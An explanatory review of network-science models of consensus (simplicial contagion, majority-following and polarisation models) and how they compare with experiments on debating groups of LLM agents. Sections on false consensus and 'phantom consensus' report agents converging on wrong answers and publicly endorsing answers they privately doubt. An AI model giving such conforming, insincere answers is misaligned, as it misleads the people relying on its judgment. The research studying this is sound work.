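# Do group interactions make consensus among LLM agents abrupt and false? Simplicial models of opinion tested against experiments

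## Group interactions, abrupt change and false consensus: what the terms mean

Several language models can work on a question together, with each giving an answer, reading the others' answers and revising its own. Network scientists, who study systems of linked parts, have long modelled people reaching agreement through a similar process. Some of their models predict that when people influence each other in groups of three or more, and not only in pairs, agreement can arrive suddenly, depend on a critical number of early supporters, or give way to two lasting camps. Experiments on groups of language models now bear on these predictions, but comparing the two is hard, partly because papers define "abrupt" and "consensus" differently.

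### One listener, two colleagues

Suppose an agent must support or oppose a proposal and, left alone, supports it half the time. Reading either of two colleagues' arguments on its own raises that to 60 per cent. If the two effects simply add, reading both arguments in one meeting raises support to 70 per cent. Support might instead rise to 85 per cent, because two colleagues who agree exert a pressure that neither exerts alone, or only to 62 per cent, because the second argument repeats the first. The agent's responses to each argument alone would not be enough to predict either of these last two figures.

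A *pairwise interaction* is the influence of one agent on another when that influence does not depend on who else is present. A *higher-order* or *group interaction* is an influence of several agents together that differs from the combined influence of each taken singly. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, give a compact condition. Let f(1,0) be the agent's response to the first colleague alone, f(0,1) its response to the second alone, f(1,1) its response to both and f(0,0) its response to neither. If the two influences merely add up, then

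f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1).

In the example, 50 + 70 = 60 + 60, and the meeting adds nothing. With 85 in place of 70 the equation fails.

If each colleague alone moved the agent from 50 to 80 per cent, adding the two effects would predict 110 per cent, which is not a probability. A common remedy is to add on the scale of log-odds, where each colleague moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and the two together should move them to 16:1, or 94 per cent. The same behaviour can therefore look like a group effect on one scale and pairwise influence on another, so anyone claiming a group interaction has to state which scale they are using. Some rules involve a group interaction on any sensible scale, such as when an agent changes its mind if exactly one colleague objects, but not if neither or both do.

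An ordinary network draws agents as nodes and joins them in pairs with lines, so it looks the same whether three agents held one meeting or three private conversations. A *hypergraph* can show the difference because its links, called *hyperedges*, can join any number of nodes. The meeting then becomes a single hyperedge, drawn as a shaded triangle covering all three nodes. A *simplicial complex* is a hypergraph in which every smaller group inside a linked group must also have its own link, so the shaded triangle must include its three edges. According to the review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), this is a fairly safe assumption for social groups, since people who meet as three also deal with each other in pairs. It is less safe for scientific papers, because three people may write one together even if no two of them ever wrote one as a pair.

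The drawing does not show how the influence works. An agent that changes its answer only when both of its neighbours disagree with it follows a group rule, even on a network that contains only lines. Three agents inside a shaded triangle, meanwhile, may influence each other only one to one. According to *Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions* (2026), whether a group interaction is present depends on the dynamics, not on the network's shape. A group interaction is *reducible* if it can be rewritten exactly as pairwise influence.

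### How LLM agents exchange answers

In these experiments, an *LLM agent* is a language model that receives repeated prompts, reads other agents' answers, and gives or revises its own. Its weights stay fixed, so other agents can influence it only through the text in its prompt.

The best-known arrangement is *multi-agent debate*, which goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. Each copy then sees the others' responses and is asked to update its answer, and this step repeats for a few rounds. Most runs in that paper used three agents and two rounds. On arithmetic problems, debate reached 81.8 per cent accuracy, against 69.0 for a majority vote among agents that never communicated. The agents nearly always ended on one shared answer, although the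 procedure does not guarantee this. Prompts that made them more stubborn produced longer debates and better final answers, so how strongly the agents influence one another depends partly on the wording of the prompt. However, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that debate does not consistently beat a single well-prompted model, or a vote over independent samples, on tasks with known answers.

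Current versions differ mostly in detail. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), each agent sees its own previous answer and every other agent's answer, stated confidence and reasoning, with a warning that the others may be wrong. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) adds a "reflection" control, in which the same agents reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. This separates the effect of communication from the effect of thinking twice.

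Physicists tend to prefer larger populations and simpler interactions. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) pick one agent at random from a population of, say, 50, tell it the opinions of all the others, ask which of two opinions it supports, and repeat. The agents don't remember earlier turns or offer arguments.

### Three things that "abrupt" can mean

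With two opinions, A and B, one number describes the whole group. The *collective opinion* m is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, so it runs from −1 (all B) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (all A). If the group stays split into two opposed camps, it is in a *polarised state*. De Marzo and colleagues found that two quantities describe an agent's behaviour well: its *conformity strength* β, how strongly it follows the majority it sees, and its *bias* h, its own leaning towards A (positive) or B (negative). An agent that sees collective opinion m chooses A with probability ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}, where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. If every agent behaves this way, the group is at rest when its collective opinion reproduces itself:

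m = tanh[β(m + h)].

This one equation is enough to show why it matters which quantity varies.

**A jump as the strength of influence varies.** When the bias is zero and the strength of influence β is below 1, the only resting state is an even split. Above 1, the group leans to one side or the other, with the size of m about 0.17 at β = 1.01, 0.50 at β = 1.1 and 0.86 at β = 1.5. Physicists call this transition *continuous* because m rises steeply but doesn't jump. In a *discontinuous* or *explosive* transition, the collective state jumps when the parameter changes only slightly. Battiston, Amico and colleagues (2021) argue in *The physics of higher-order interactions in complex systems* that group interactions offer a general route to discontinuous transitions, though they say that a general proof is lacking. Their leading example is the simplicial contagion model, in which a behaviour spreads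 through both pairs and groups of three.

**A jump as bias, or a fixed minority, varies.** With β held at 2, a group that starts out favouring B keeps a somewhat smaller B majority as the bias h towards A gradually rises. When h reaches about 0.27, m jumps from roughly −0.71 to +0.99. If h is then lowered, the group stays with A until h falls to about −0.27. Between those two values the group has two stable states under identical conditions (*bistability*), and the one it occupies depends on its past (*hysteresis*). Agents that never change their answer can have the same effect as the bias. When De Marzo and colleagues raised and then lowered the number of such stubborn agents, the model Gemma 3 27B switched sides at different points on the way up and on the way down.

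So the same equation gives a smooth transition as β varies and a jump as h varies. A report that a group "shows an abrupt transition" is nearly useless without the name of the parameter that was varied.

**Fast convergence** means that a group agrees within a round or two while no parameter varies. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), each of seven judges saw the verdicts of the other six, and one round of debate raised the rate of unanimity from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent. But a group can agree quickly at every setting of β and h, with no jump between settings. If anything, speed seems to be a poor sign of a nearby tipping point, because in the models consensus takes longest when a group starts close to one.

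### Critical mass, and why small groups blur it

In a bistable group, the starting point can decide the outcome. The *critical mass* is the initial share of supporters above which the group moves to their side. The simplest example is the physicist Serge Galam's majority model, described in *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026). People meet in random groups of three, adopt their group's majority view, and then reshuffle into new groups. The critical mass in this model is one half. If 55 per cent of people support A at the start, 57 per cent do after one round, 61 per cent after two and more than 99 per cent after eight. A bias changes the critical mass. In the equation above, with β = 2 and a slight bias of 0.1 towards A, about 40 per cent initial support for A is enough.

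These figures hold for a very large population. Toral and Tessone examine smaller ones in *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation*. A true phase transition needs infinitely many agents. In a finite group whose members answer with some randomness, the probability of any outcome is a sum of finitely many smooth terms, so it changes smoothly with the parameter, though the change can be steep. For Galam's model, they find that chance rather than the initial majority can decide the result within a band around the threshold. The width of this band is of order 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. That is about a tenth of a percentage point for a million agents and about 32 points for ten, which leaves little outside the band.

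Groups of three to ten agents can therefore show only a *crossover*, a steep but smooth change where an infinite group would have a transition. In a group of three, the starting share of agents who hold a given opinion can take only four values, and one unlucky answer may move the group from one "stable" state to the other. Researchers can still look for signs of an underlying transition by enlarging the group and checking whether the change gets steeper.

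### False consensus needs a right answer

A *false consensus* occurs when all agents agree on an answer that is wrong by an outside standard. When counted over many debates, it is called *wrong unanimity*. Some papers use a looser criterion. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) requires only that a measure of the group's convergence on a false claim stay above a set threshold for several rounds.

Either way, someone has to know the correct answer. Batra and colleagues therefore divide their 2,400 test questions into 1,700 with a reference answer and 700 without. On the 700, a change of mind shows only that influence occurred. For the same reason, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, separately measure how often an initial disagreement ends in unanimity and, only for questions with a correct option, how often that unanimity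 is right. Some of their instructions about how agents should regard each other made agreement both more frequent and less accurate.

False consensus is easy to confuse with phantom consensus, which is public agreement that the members' private judgments do not support. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) showed agents ambiguous comments attributed to the agents' colleagues, and the accuracy of one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 77 per cent in private to 29 per cent in public. That model's public agreement was often wrong as well as insincere, but a group can also publicly endorse a correct answer that most of its members privately doubt. The experimenters wrote the comments, so the agreement did not come from agents persuading each other.

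The models of opinion do not represent any of this. *Opinion dynamics*, the review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), defines an opinion as a subjective view, as opposed to a statement that is true or false whoever holds it. The equation for m stays the same if the labels A and B are swapped and the signs of m and h are reversed, so it does not mark either side as correct. When De Marzo and colleagues call a population "misaligned", they mean that it has settled against the agents' own bias, whether or not it is mistaken. Such a model can predict agreement, or lock-in on one side, but it can predict error only if one adds whether the bias favours the right answer. Conformity can protect the group from a stray mistake if the bias favours the right answer, but it locks the mistake in if the bias does not.

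### Three questions that need separate evidence

The experiments bear on three questions. Do groups of LLM agents change abruptly, and as which parameter varies? Do they agree on wrong answers? Does group interaction cause either effect, or would pairwise influence, shared bias or copying be enough? For the inferences that matter here, a yes to one question does not establish a yes to another.

An abrupt change does not prove that there is group interaction. Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli (2026) favour higher-order models, but in *When higher-order interactions matter* they warn against inferring one from the other. Rommens and colleagues point to oscillators that synchronise explosively with only pairwise coupling. The majority-following rule above is another example. In a group of fixed size, an agent's log-odds of choosing A are 2β(m + h), where m is an average over the other agents,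 so each of them contributes a fixed amount regardless of who else is present. The influence is therefore entirely pairwise on the log-odds scale, yet the group's opinion still changes abruptly as h varies.

A wrong consensus also doesn't show that the agents influenced one another. If three copies of a model each have a 90 per cent chance of giving the same wrong answer, and they answer independently, they will be unanimously wrong 73 per cent of the time. Even when agreement rises sharply after a debate, the debate may have caused less of the increase than it seems. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* found that asking judges to look again, without showing them the other judges' responses, reproduced 79.6 per cent of the rise in unanimity.

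To isolate the effect of the group itself, an experiment has to change how agents meet without changing who meets whom or how often. So far only Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026), in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, have done this with LLM agents. They measured a single round of responses to debate motions with no correct answer, so their results are evidence about cause, but not about whether consensus is abrupt or false.

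## The simplicial contagion model: how groups of three make adoption jump

Much of the case for expecting group influence to produce jumps rests on a model of how a norm, product or habit spreads. *Simplicial models of social contagion* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2019) takes a standard epidemic model and adds extra pressure on a person who meets two adopters together. With enough of that pressure, adoption rises suddenly rather than gradually. The full algebra is short and shows which parameter has to vary for the jump to appear.

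### From three rules to one equation

The model places people on a simplicial complex made of links and shaded triangles. Each person either has adopted the behaviour or hasn't, and three rules apply at every time step:

- A non-adopter adopts with probability r through each link to an adopter.
- A non-adopter in a triangle whose other two members have both adopted gets a further chance to adopt, with probability r_Δ.
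- An adopter drops the behaviour with probability μ, whatever other people are doing.

Suppose r is 2 per cent and r_Δ is 10 per cent. A person who meets two adopters separately then adopts about 4 per cent of the time, twice as often as with one. If the three people form a triangle, the person adopts about 14 per cent of the time. This is a group interaction by the additivity condition given earlier, since 0 + 14 is not 2 + 2. A triangle with only one adopter adds nothing beyond the effect of the link. *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, a review by Ferraz de Arruda, Aleta and Moreno (2024), describes other models in which a group exerts pressure once a set number of its members have adopted.

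Following every person separately is impractical, so Iacopini and colleagues use a *mean-field* approximation. It gives everyone the average number of links, k, and of triangles, k_Δ, and treats the states of any two people as independent. Let ρ be the share of adopters. Adopters drop out at a rate μρ. Non-adopters make up a share 1 − ρ of the population and have an average of kρ links to adopters, so links create new adopters at a rate rkρ(1 − ρ). A triangle can convert a non-adopter only if its other two members have both adopted, which has probability ρ², so triangles create new adopters at a rate r_Δk_Δρ²(1 − ρ).

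Now measure time in units of 1/μ, the average time for which an adopter keeps the behaviour, and write λ = rk/μ and λ_Δ = r_Δk_Δ/μ. The result is

dρ/dt = −ρ + λρ(1 − ρ) + λ_Δρ²(1 − ρ).

The first parameter, λ, is the number of people a lone adopter would recruit through links before dropping the behaviour. The second, λ_Δ, measures the strength of the triangles on the same scale.

### Two stable states

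The population is at rest when dρ/dt = 0. One solution is ρ = 0, since nobody can catch a behaviour that nobody has. Dividing by ρ gives the condition for any others:

(1 − ρ)(λ + λ_Δρ) = 1.

The left-hand side is the number of recruits per adopter when a share ρ has already adopted. Adoption grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, λ_Δρ² − (λ_Δ − λ)ρ + (1 − λ) = 0, with solutions

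ρ± = [λ_Δ − λ ± √((λ_Δ + λ)² − 4λ_Δ)] / 2λ_Δ.

The square root is real when λ is at least 2√λ_Δ − λ_Δ. This threshold equals 1 − (√λ_Δ − 1)², so it never exceeds 1. Just below λ = 1, the two solutions have the same sign because their product, (1 − λ)/λ_Δ, is positive. Their sum is (λ_Δ − λ)/λ_Δ. If λ_Δ is above 1, the sum is positive, so both solutions are possible shares of the population. If λ_Δ is 1 or less, neither solution is positive, and adoption can only grow smoothly from zero as λ passes 1.

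So when λ_Δ is above 1, adoption has three resting states (0, ρ− and ρ+) for λ between 2√λ_Δ − λ_Δ and 1. Below ρ−, each adopter recruits fewer than one replacement on average, and adoption dies out. Between ρ− and ρ+ adoption grows, and above ρ+ it falls back to ρ+. Zero and ρ+ are therefore stable, and ρ− is the critical mass that separates them.

With λ_Δ = 2.5, coexistence begins at λ ≈ 0.66. The formula then gives:

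| λ | Critical mass | Stable high level of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | none: adoption always dies out |
| 0.7 | 26% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1.1 | 0 | 62% |

If λ rises slowly in a population with only a handful of adopters, adoption stays near zero at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, because a handful is below the critical mass. When λ passes 1, adoption jumps to about 60 per cent. If λ then falls, adoption declines gradually to about 37 per cent, and collapses to zero only when λ drops below 0.66. Without triangles, adoption would rise smoothly, reaching 9 per cent at λ = 1.1.

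A few adopters can start a behaviour only if λ, the pairwise part, is above 1, however large λ_Δ is. When λ is below 1, raising λ_Δ only lowers the critical mass and raises the level of adoption that a large enough minority can sustain. Once λ_Δ reaches 4, triangles can keep a behaviour going even with λ = 0.

### What the squared term does

In a purely pairwise version of this model, recruits per adopter equal λ(1 − ρ). This number falls as adoption spreads, because adopters increasingly meet people who have already adopted. It can cross 1 at most once, so the population can settle at no more than one level of adoption.

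Reinforcement by two adopters together works in the opposite direction, growing stronger as adoption rises. At 1 per cent adoption, the chance that two given members of a triangle have both adopted is one in 10,000. With λ = 0.8 and λ_Δ = 2.5, triangles then produce only about 3 per cent as many new adopters as links do, but at 30 per cent adoption they produce nearly as many. Recruits per adopter therefore start at 0.8, rise past 1 at 15 per cent adoption, peak at about 1.09 at 34 per cent, and fall below 1 again at 53 per cent. When a behaviour spreads more easily as more people adopt it, a small share of adopters can shrink under the same conditions that let a larger share grow.

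The jump depends on a term in the growth rate that rises faster than in proportion to ρ, and groups of three are one way of getting such a term. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues mention others that need only pairs, including diseases that help each other spread and networks in which people replace their infected contacts with healthy ones.

Kiss, Bick and Simon (2024), in *Decoding how higher-order network interactions shape complex contagion dynamics*, found that several contagion models reduce to equations of the same polynomial form, and worked out which outcomes each form allows. In one well-mixed population, interactions among up to three people give either a smooth start to adoption or the two stable states described above. Adding interactions among four can produce two different non-zero levels of adoption that are both stable. Two linked populations can also have several such levels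 with groups of no more than three. Triangles still seem to be enough to make adoption jump. *Higher-order contagion processes in 3.99 dimensions* (2025) finds that the terms they contribute can drive a discontinuous transition at large scales, where terms from bigger groups become irrelevant.

### Simulations on contact networks

Iacopini and colleagues checked the approximation by simulating the three rules directly, first on random simplicial complexes. In a population of 2,000, with about 20 links and six triangles per person and λ_Δ = 2.5, adoption over a range of λ below 1 died out when 1 per cent of people started as adopters but persisted when 40 per cent did. In single runs at λ = 0.75, adoption rose if it started above the predicted critical mass of 20 per cent and fell if it started below. With λ_Δ = 0.8, adoption rose smoothly as λ increased from 1, as the theory predicts.

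They also used records of face-to-face contact in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school, collected at 20-second resolution by the SocioPatterns project. They cut the records into five-minute windows, treated any three people who were all in contact with one another within a window as a triangle, and kept the 20% of links and triangles that appeared most often. Because the resulting networks were small, they generated larger artificial ones with the same statistics. In all four settings, the transition was smooth at λ_Δ = 0.8 and was a jump with hysteresis at λ_Δ = 2.

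These simulations show that the jump still occurs on networks with realistic, uneven patterns of contact, but they are not evidence that people adopt behaviour in this way. The sensors recorded only who stood near whom, and the experimenters added the rule that two adopters together exert extra pressure. The triangles are also inferred, because three people in mutual contact during the same five minutes may have talked as a group or in separate pairs.

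Comparing the model's critical mass with observed values is also a weak test of the model. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that the share of committed people needed to overturn a convention ranges from 25 to 40 per cent in some observational studies down to 0.3 per cent for changes in English usage. With λ and λ_Δ both free, the formula can produce any of those values. Their review describes empirical validation of higher-order contagion models as "scant".

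### Group interactions alone do not guarantee a jump

The mean-field equation treats the people around a non-adopter as independent draws from the whole population. In real networks, a person's groups tend to contain the same few people, and later work found that this can remove the jump.

Malizia, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperedge overlap drives explosive transitions in systems with higher-order interactions*, measured how much a person's groups of three share members. Someone in four such groups could meet as many as eight different people in them, which gives an overlap score of 0, or as few as four, which gives a score of 1. Meeting six people gives a score of 0.5. To test the effect of overlap, they built networks of 1,000 nodes in which every node had five links and six triangles, then swapped members between triangles to lower the overlap without changing the number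 of links or triangles per node.

With λ_Δ fixed at 3, the mean-field equation predicts a jump in adoption. In simulations, adoption jumped when overlap was 0.1, with two stable states below the jump, but rose smoothly when overlap was 0.8, even though the strength and number of group interactions were the same. Similarly, models of coupled oscillators synchronised abruptly at an overlap of 0.06 and gradually at 0.6.

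The way they built the networks suggests why. At maximum overlap the nodes sit in tight clusters of five, every triangle lies inside a cluster, and each node has a single link to the outside. Two adopters can then reinforce each other's influence only on people in their own small circle. Each cluster may well tip suddenly, but the clusters tip at different times, and the total over 200 of them changes gradually. Low overlap is also not an exotic condition that only a theorist would construct, and neither is high overlap. Across 39 networks drawn from face-to-face contact, brain wiring, scientific co-authorship, online shopping and other sources, the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. (The researchers had to infer many of those groups from pairwise records too, which they list as a limitation.)

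*Nesting*, a separate property, is the fraction of pairs inside larger groups that also have a link of their own. *Nested hyperedges promote the onset of collective transitions but suppress explosive behavior* (Malizia, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) shows that nesting makes it easier for a behaviour to start spreading but harder for adoption to jump. In networks with five links and two triangles per node and no nesting, a behaviour could start from a few adopters only when λ exceeded 1.25, and a jump required λ_Δ above 0.64. More nesting lowered the first threshold and raised the second. With complete nesting, adoption rose smoothly at λ_Δ = 3 and still jumped at λ_Δ = 4, though the jump was weaker.

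Both effects arise because nesting changes how triangles become active. Where links and triangles are independent, a triangle acts only after two of its members have each picked up the behaviour elsewhere, which almost never happens near zero adoption. In a nested triangle, the first adopter can recruit the second through the link between them, and the two can then influence the third. Triangles therefore help from the beginning, which brings the onset forward. But they now act on people whom the links were already reaching, so the late surge that produced two stable states largely disappears. The same pattern appeared with groups of four, in a model of magnetic spins and in coupled oscillators.

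Nesting hinders the jump in sparse networks but matters little when each person has many links. This explains why Iacopini and colleagues found a jump on simplicial complexes, which are completely nested by definition. Their networks had 15 or more links per person, so most links led outside any given triangle. Malizia, Guzmán and colleagues find that as the number of links grows, the λ_Δ needed for a jump approaches 1, the original mean-field result, whether or not the groups are nested.

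Keating and Hébert-Dufresne (2025), in *Loops, not groups*, studied a one-off cascade in which each adopter gets a single chance to pass the behaviour on and then becomes inactive. In their model, a second exposure within a triangle had a higher chance of transmission than the first, for example 40 per cent instead of 5. They tested this boost separately for two kinds of triangle. When the second adopter had caught the behaviour from the first, inside the triangle, the boost made cascades larger and more likely, but the transition stayed continuous. The size of the cascade jumped only when the boost applied to triangles where the two adopters had caught the behaviour through separate chains. On this account, a jump needs the reinforcing adopters to have been recruited independently, which is what the ρ² in the mean-field equation assumes.

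The conditions for a jump aren't entirely settled. *Disentangling the role of heterogeneity and hyperedge overlap in explosive contagion* (2025) finds that, when adopters do not return to their original state, nesting changes when group influence takes over from pairwise influence but does not remove the explosive transition. *The effect of heterogeneity on hypergraph contagion models* finds that jumps are harder to get when people differ widely in how many pairwise contacts they have, and easier when they differ widely in how many groups they belong to. In *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement*, Lamata-Otín, Malizia and colleagues (2026) point out that studies reporting jumps typically assume that groups reshuffle infinitely fast. With realistic turnover and group sizes, they found four regimes, in which the transition could be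 smooth or abrupt and the activity could be widespread or confined to part of the network.

### A debate is one small, fully connected group

A debate in which everyone reads everyone is an extreme case of overlap. If every set of three among seven agents counts as a triangle, each agent belongs to 15 triangles. Those triangles could contain 30 different colleagues but contain only six, so the overlap score is 1. Every pair also has a link, so nesting is complete too.

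Adoption can still jump in such a debate. *Insights from exact social contagion dynamics on networks with higher-order structures* (2023) analyses this arrangement, with links and triangles among everyone, and proves that the mean-field equation, including its two stable states, becomes exact as the number of people goes to infinity. Overlap seems to smooth the transition when it divides a large network into small circles, but everyone in a debate belongs to the same circle.

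A debate's small size is the better reason to doubt that it will show a clean jump, because small groups blur any transition. At λ = 0.8 and λ_Δ = 2.5, the critical mass in a group of seven is one agent, and the high state has about four adopters. If all of them revert by chance, adoption cannot restart.

Unlike a debate, the model describes the adoption of a single behaviour, and only adopters influence others. Non-adopters never persuade an adopter to give the behaviour up, and adopters drop it at the same rate whatever their neighbours do. In a debate, an agent choosing between answers A and B is under pressure from both sides, and it may produce either answer without copying anyone, so support for A can rise again from zero. The model also does not predict consensus. Even just after the jump at λ = 1, about 40 per cent of people are non-adopters at any moment, and if they all counted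 as holding opinion B, the collective opinion m would be only 0.2.

Some models include two contagions that inhibit each other. In these models, the jump is often in which contagion dominates, and less often in whether anything spreads at all, according to the review *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks* (2026). This is closer to a debate, but unlike models with two competing opinions, it doesn't let agents persuade each other to switch directly from one answer to the other. Only measurement can establish whether two agreeing peers exert any such extra pressure on an LLM agent.

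## Opinion models with two sides: consensus, polarisation and missing transitions

In a disagreement, unlike in the spread of a single behaviour, two sides influence each other, so a population can settle into a lasting split as well as into agreement. Whether group interactions make consensus abrupt depends on the model. Groups of three produce an abrupt transition in some models, group interactions remove one in others, and at least two models have an abrupt transition with pairwise influence alone.

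### A model that can end in a lasting split

Pérez-Martínez, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2025), in *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions*, give each person i an opinion x_i, which can be any positive or negative number. The sign shows which side the person takes and the size shows how strongly. If people interact only through links and triangles, opinions change according to

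dx_i/dt = −x_i + K₁ Σ w_ij tanh(x_j) + K₂ Σ w_ijk tanh[(x_j + x_k)/2].

The first term represents fading memory, which makes a person whom nobody influences drift back to neutral. The second adds up the pull of each neighbour j towards that neighbour's own side, with K₁ setting the strength of pairwise influence. Because tanh never exceeds 1, someone with an extreme opinion pulls barely harder than someone who is merely convinced. The third term adds up the pull of each triangle towards the average opinion of its other two members, with strength K₂.

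That averaging makes the triangle a group interaction. Suppose your two colleagues hold opinions of +10 and −4, and you give them equal weight. Separately, they pull you in opposite directions with almost equal force, so their effects nearly cancel. In a triangle, you respond to their average of +3, which is enough to pull you towards the more extreme colleague's side at nearly full strength. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues chose this rule to represent what psychologists call *group polarisation*. Despite its name, this is the tendency of a group that leans mildly one way to lean further that way after a discussion, as when a jury that is fairly sure of guilt becomes very sure.

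The weights w represent *homophily*, here the tendency to heed people with similar opinions to one's own. A neighbour's weight is inversely proportional to the distance between the two opinions raised to the power η. At η = 0 all neighbours count equally. At η = 1 a neighbour twice as far away counts half as much, and at η = 2 a quarter as much. A triangle's weight depends in the same way on the sum of the distances to its other two members. A person's weights sum to one across their links, and separately across their triangles.

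The population can end up in three kinds of state. In *neutral consensus* everyone is close to zero, and in *radical consensus* everyone holds a strong opinion on the same side. The third is the polarised state. Neutral consensus is stable only if K₁ + K₂ is below 1. To see why, suppose that everyone holds nearly the same opinion x. The equation then shrinks to

dx/dt = −x + (K₁ + K₂) tanh x.

With y = tanh x, the population is at rest when y = tanh[(K₁ + K₂)y], which is the majority-following equation for m from the first section with no bias and with K₁ + K₂ in place of β. Its solution grows smoothly from zero as K₁ + K₂ passes 1, reaching x = ±0.55 when K₁ + K₂ = 1.1. So a population that moves together leaves neutrality gradually as influence gets stronger, even if all of that influence comes from groups.

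### Sparse groups divide, dense groups unite

Strong influence rules out neutrality. Homophily and the arrangement of groups then determine whether the population reaches radical consensus or splits. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues held K₁ + K₂ at 20 and varied δ, the share of that sum that came from groups. Their network had 1,899 people, with an average of ten links and three triangles each. They ran every setting 100 times from random opinions between −20 and 20, and counted a run as polarised if the standard deviation of opinions exceeded the absolute value of their mean.

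With only pairwise interactions (δ = 0), every run ended polarised when η was above 1. At lower values, some runs polarised and others reached radical consensus. Polarisation was common even around η = 0.4, because a person with few neighbours can easily have none with the opposing opinion.

A little group influence made full polarisation possible at lower values of η. Weak groups can shift an opinion without flipping its sign. People whose groups all agree with them become more extreme, which moves the camps further apart. People in mixed groups become milder without changing sides, which gives the split a stable middle ground. The effect weakened when δ exceeded about 0.2, and by about 0.5 the threshold for full polarisation had returned to near η = 1.

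According to the paper's introduction, groups promote radical consensus "only when they dominate the dynamics", but in its results dominance wasn't quite enough. At η = 0.4, polarisation faded when pairs and groups had equal weight but returned as δ approached 1, with opinions more sharply concentrated at the two extremes than with pairs alone. With only three triangles each, many people belonged to no group that disagreed with them. Polarisation at intermediate η disappeared from the group-dominated regime only when the researchers also raised the number of triangles per person from three to seven and then 15. In the preprint's supplement, complete nesting also made polarisation more common, because a person's pairs and groups then exposed them to the same few people.

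Denser groups make a split harder to sustain because they are more often mixed. Suppose two camps sit at +20 and −20, and a person at +20 meets one ally and two opponents. Those three average about −7, which still pulls the person towards the negative side at full strength. Because the ally makes the group less distant than three opponents would be, homophily gives it more weight. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues calculated the minimum homophily a polarised state needs to survive in a population of 100 where every possible group interacts. This threshold rises with group size, from η = 1 for pairs.

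When η drops below that threshold, the polarised state becomes unstable and the population probably jumps to radical consensus on one side, taking the collective opinion m from near 0 to +1 or −1. Radical consensus is stable at any η, since someone surrounded by people who agree has nobody else to follow. The jump is an inference from the stability analysis, because the paper doesn't trace it. The threshold exists even with pairs alone, so groups would shift the jump but not cause it.

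In this model, two camps could persist in a fully connected debate only if agents heavily discounted their opponents' views, and the discount would have to be heavier in larger groups.

### Breaking a tie between two equal options

A more direct approach adds a second side to the contagion model from the previous section. *Symmetry breaking in collective decision-making through higher-order interactions* (March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel, 2025) presents a model inspired by insects such as honeybees, which explore possible nest sites alone but also recruit one another. Every agent is uncommitted, committed to option A or committed to option B, and the options are equally good. Committed agents recruit uncommitted ones through links, and two agents committed to the same option recruit the third member of their triangle. Unlike in the contagion model, agents can also commit spontaneously.

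Let a and b be the shares committed to A and B, and u the uncommitted share. With time measured in units of the average commitment, and λ and λ_Δ as in the contagion model,

da/dt = su − a + (λa + λ_Δa²)u,

and the same holds for b. Here s is the rate of spontaneous commitment to each option. Subtracting one equation from the other shows how the lead m = a − b changes. If ρ = a + b is the total committed share, then

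dm/dt = m[(1 − ρ)(λ + λ_Δρ) − 1].

A lead grows if the bracket is positive and shrinks if it is negative. With no triangles, the bracket is λ(1 − ρ) − 1, where λ(1 − ρ) is the number of recruits per committed agent. Once ρ settles, gains balance losses. Some gains are spontaneous, so recruitment must supply less than one replacement per committed agent. The bracket is then negative, so every lead decays and the group ends in deadlock at an even split, however strong pairwise recruitment is.

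Triangles can break the deadlock because they give the larger camp a disproportionate advantage. If 40 per cent of agents support A and 20 per cent support B, A has twice as many supporters, but two randomly chosen agents are four times as likely to both support A as to both support B.

Whether the group leaves deadlock suddenly depends on λ_Δ and s. March-Pons and colleagues find that, as λ rises, the change is smooth if λ_Δ is below 1 + 4(s + √s), and a jump with hysteresis if it is above. At s = 0.05 this boundary is about 2.1. Solving the equations on either side of it gives quite different pictures:

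- **λ_Δ = 1.5.** The lead stays at zero until λ reaches about 1.03, then grows steadily to 0.13 at λ = 1.05 and 0.31 at λ = 1.2.
- **λ_Δ = 3.9.** The lead stays at zero until λ reaches about 0.41, then jumps to 0.63. If λ falls again, the majority survives until about 0.05, where the lead collapses from 0.44 to zero.

More spontaneous commitment makes an abrupt transition harder to produce. With s = 0, the boundary is λ_Δ = 1, as in the contagion model, and all the committed agents end up with the same option. When s exceeds ¼, the transition is smooth for every value of λ_Δ.

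Simulations showed both kinds of transition on random simplicial complexes with 2,000 agents and on a network built from contacts in a high school. With spontaneous commitment, the range of λ with two stable states was narrower than the theory predicts, but it widened as the population grew. We would expect this if small size were blurring a real transition.

A population can also break deadlock without group interactions, through a purely pairwise mechanism called *cross-inhibition*, in which committed agents talk opponents out of their commitment. March-Pons and colleagues cite earlier work on this mechanism but leave it out of their own model, so their agents have to become uncommitted before they can change sides. LLM agents in a debate can switch answers directly, so the proof that pairwise interactions lead to deadlock is a poor guide to what they will do.

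### Peer pressure when people can change their contacts

People who disagree may also stop talking to each other. In the *voter model*, a standard model of imitation, one of two disagreeing neighbours adopts the other's opinion. An *adaptive* version also lets people replace a disagreeing neighbour with someone who shares their view. One opinion eventually takes over if this rewiring is rare, but if it is frequent, the network splits into two separate groups, each with a single opinion.

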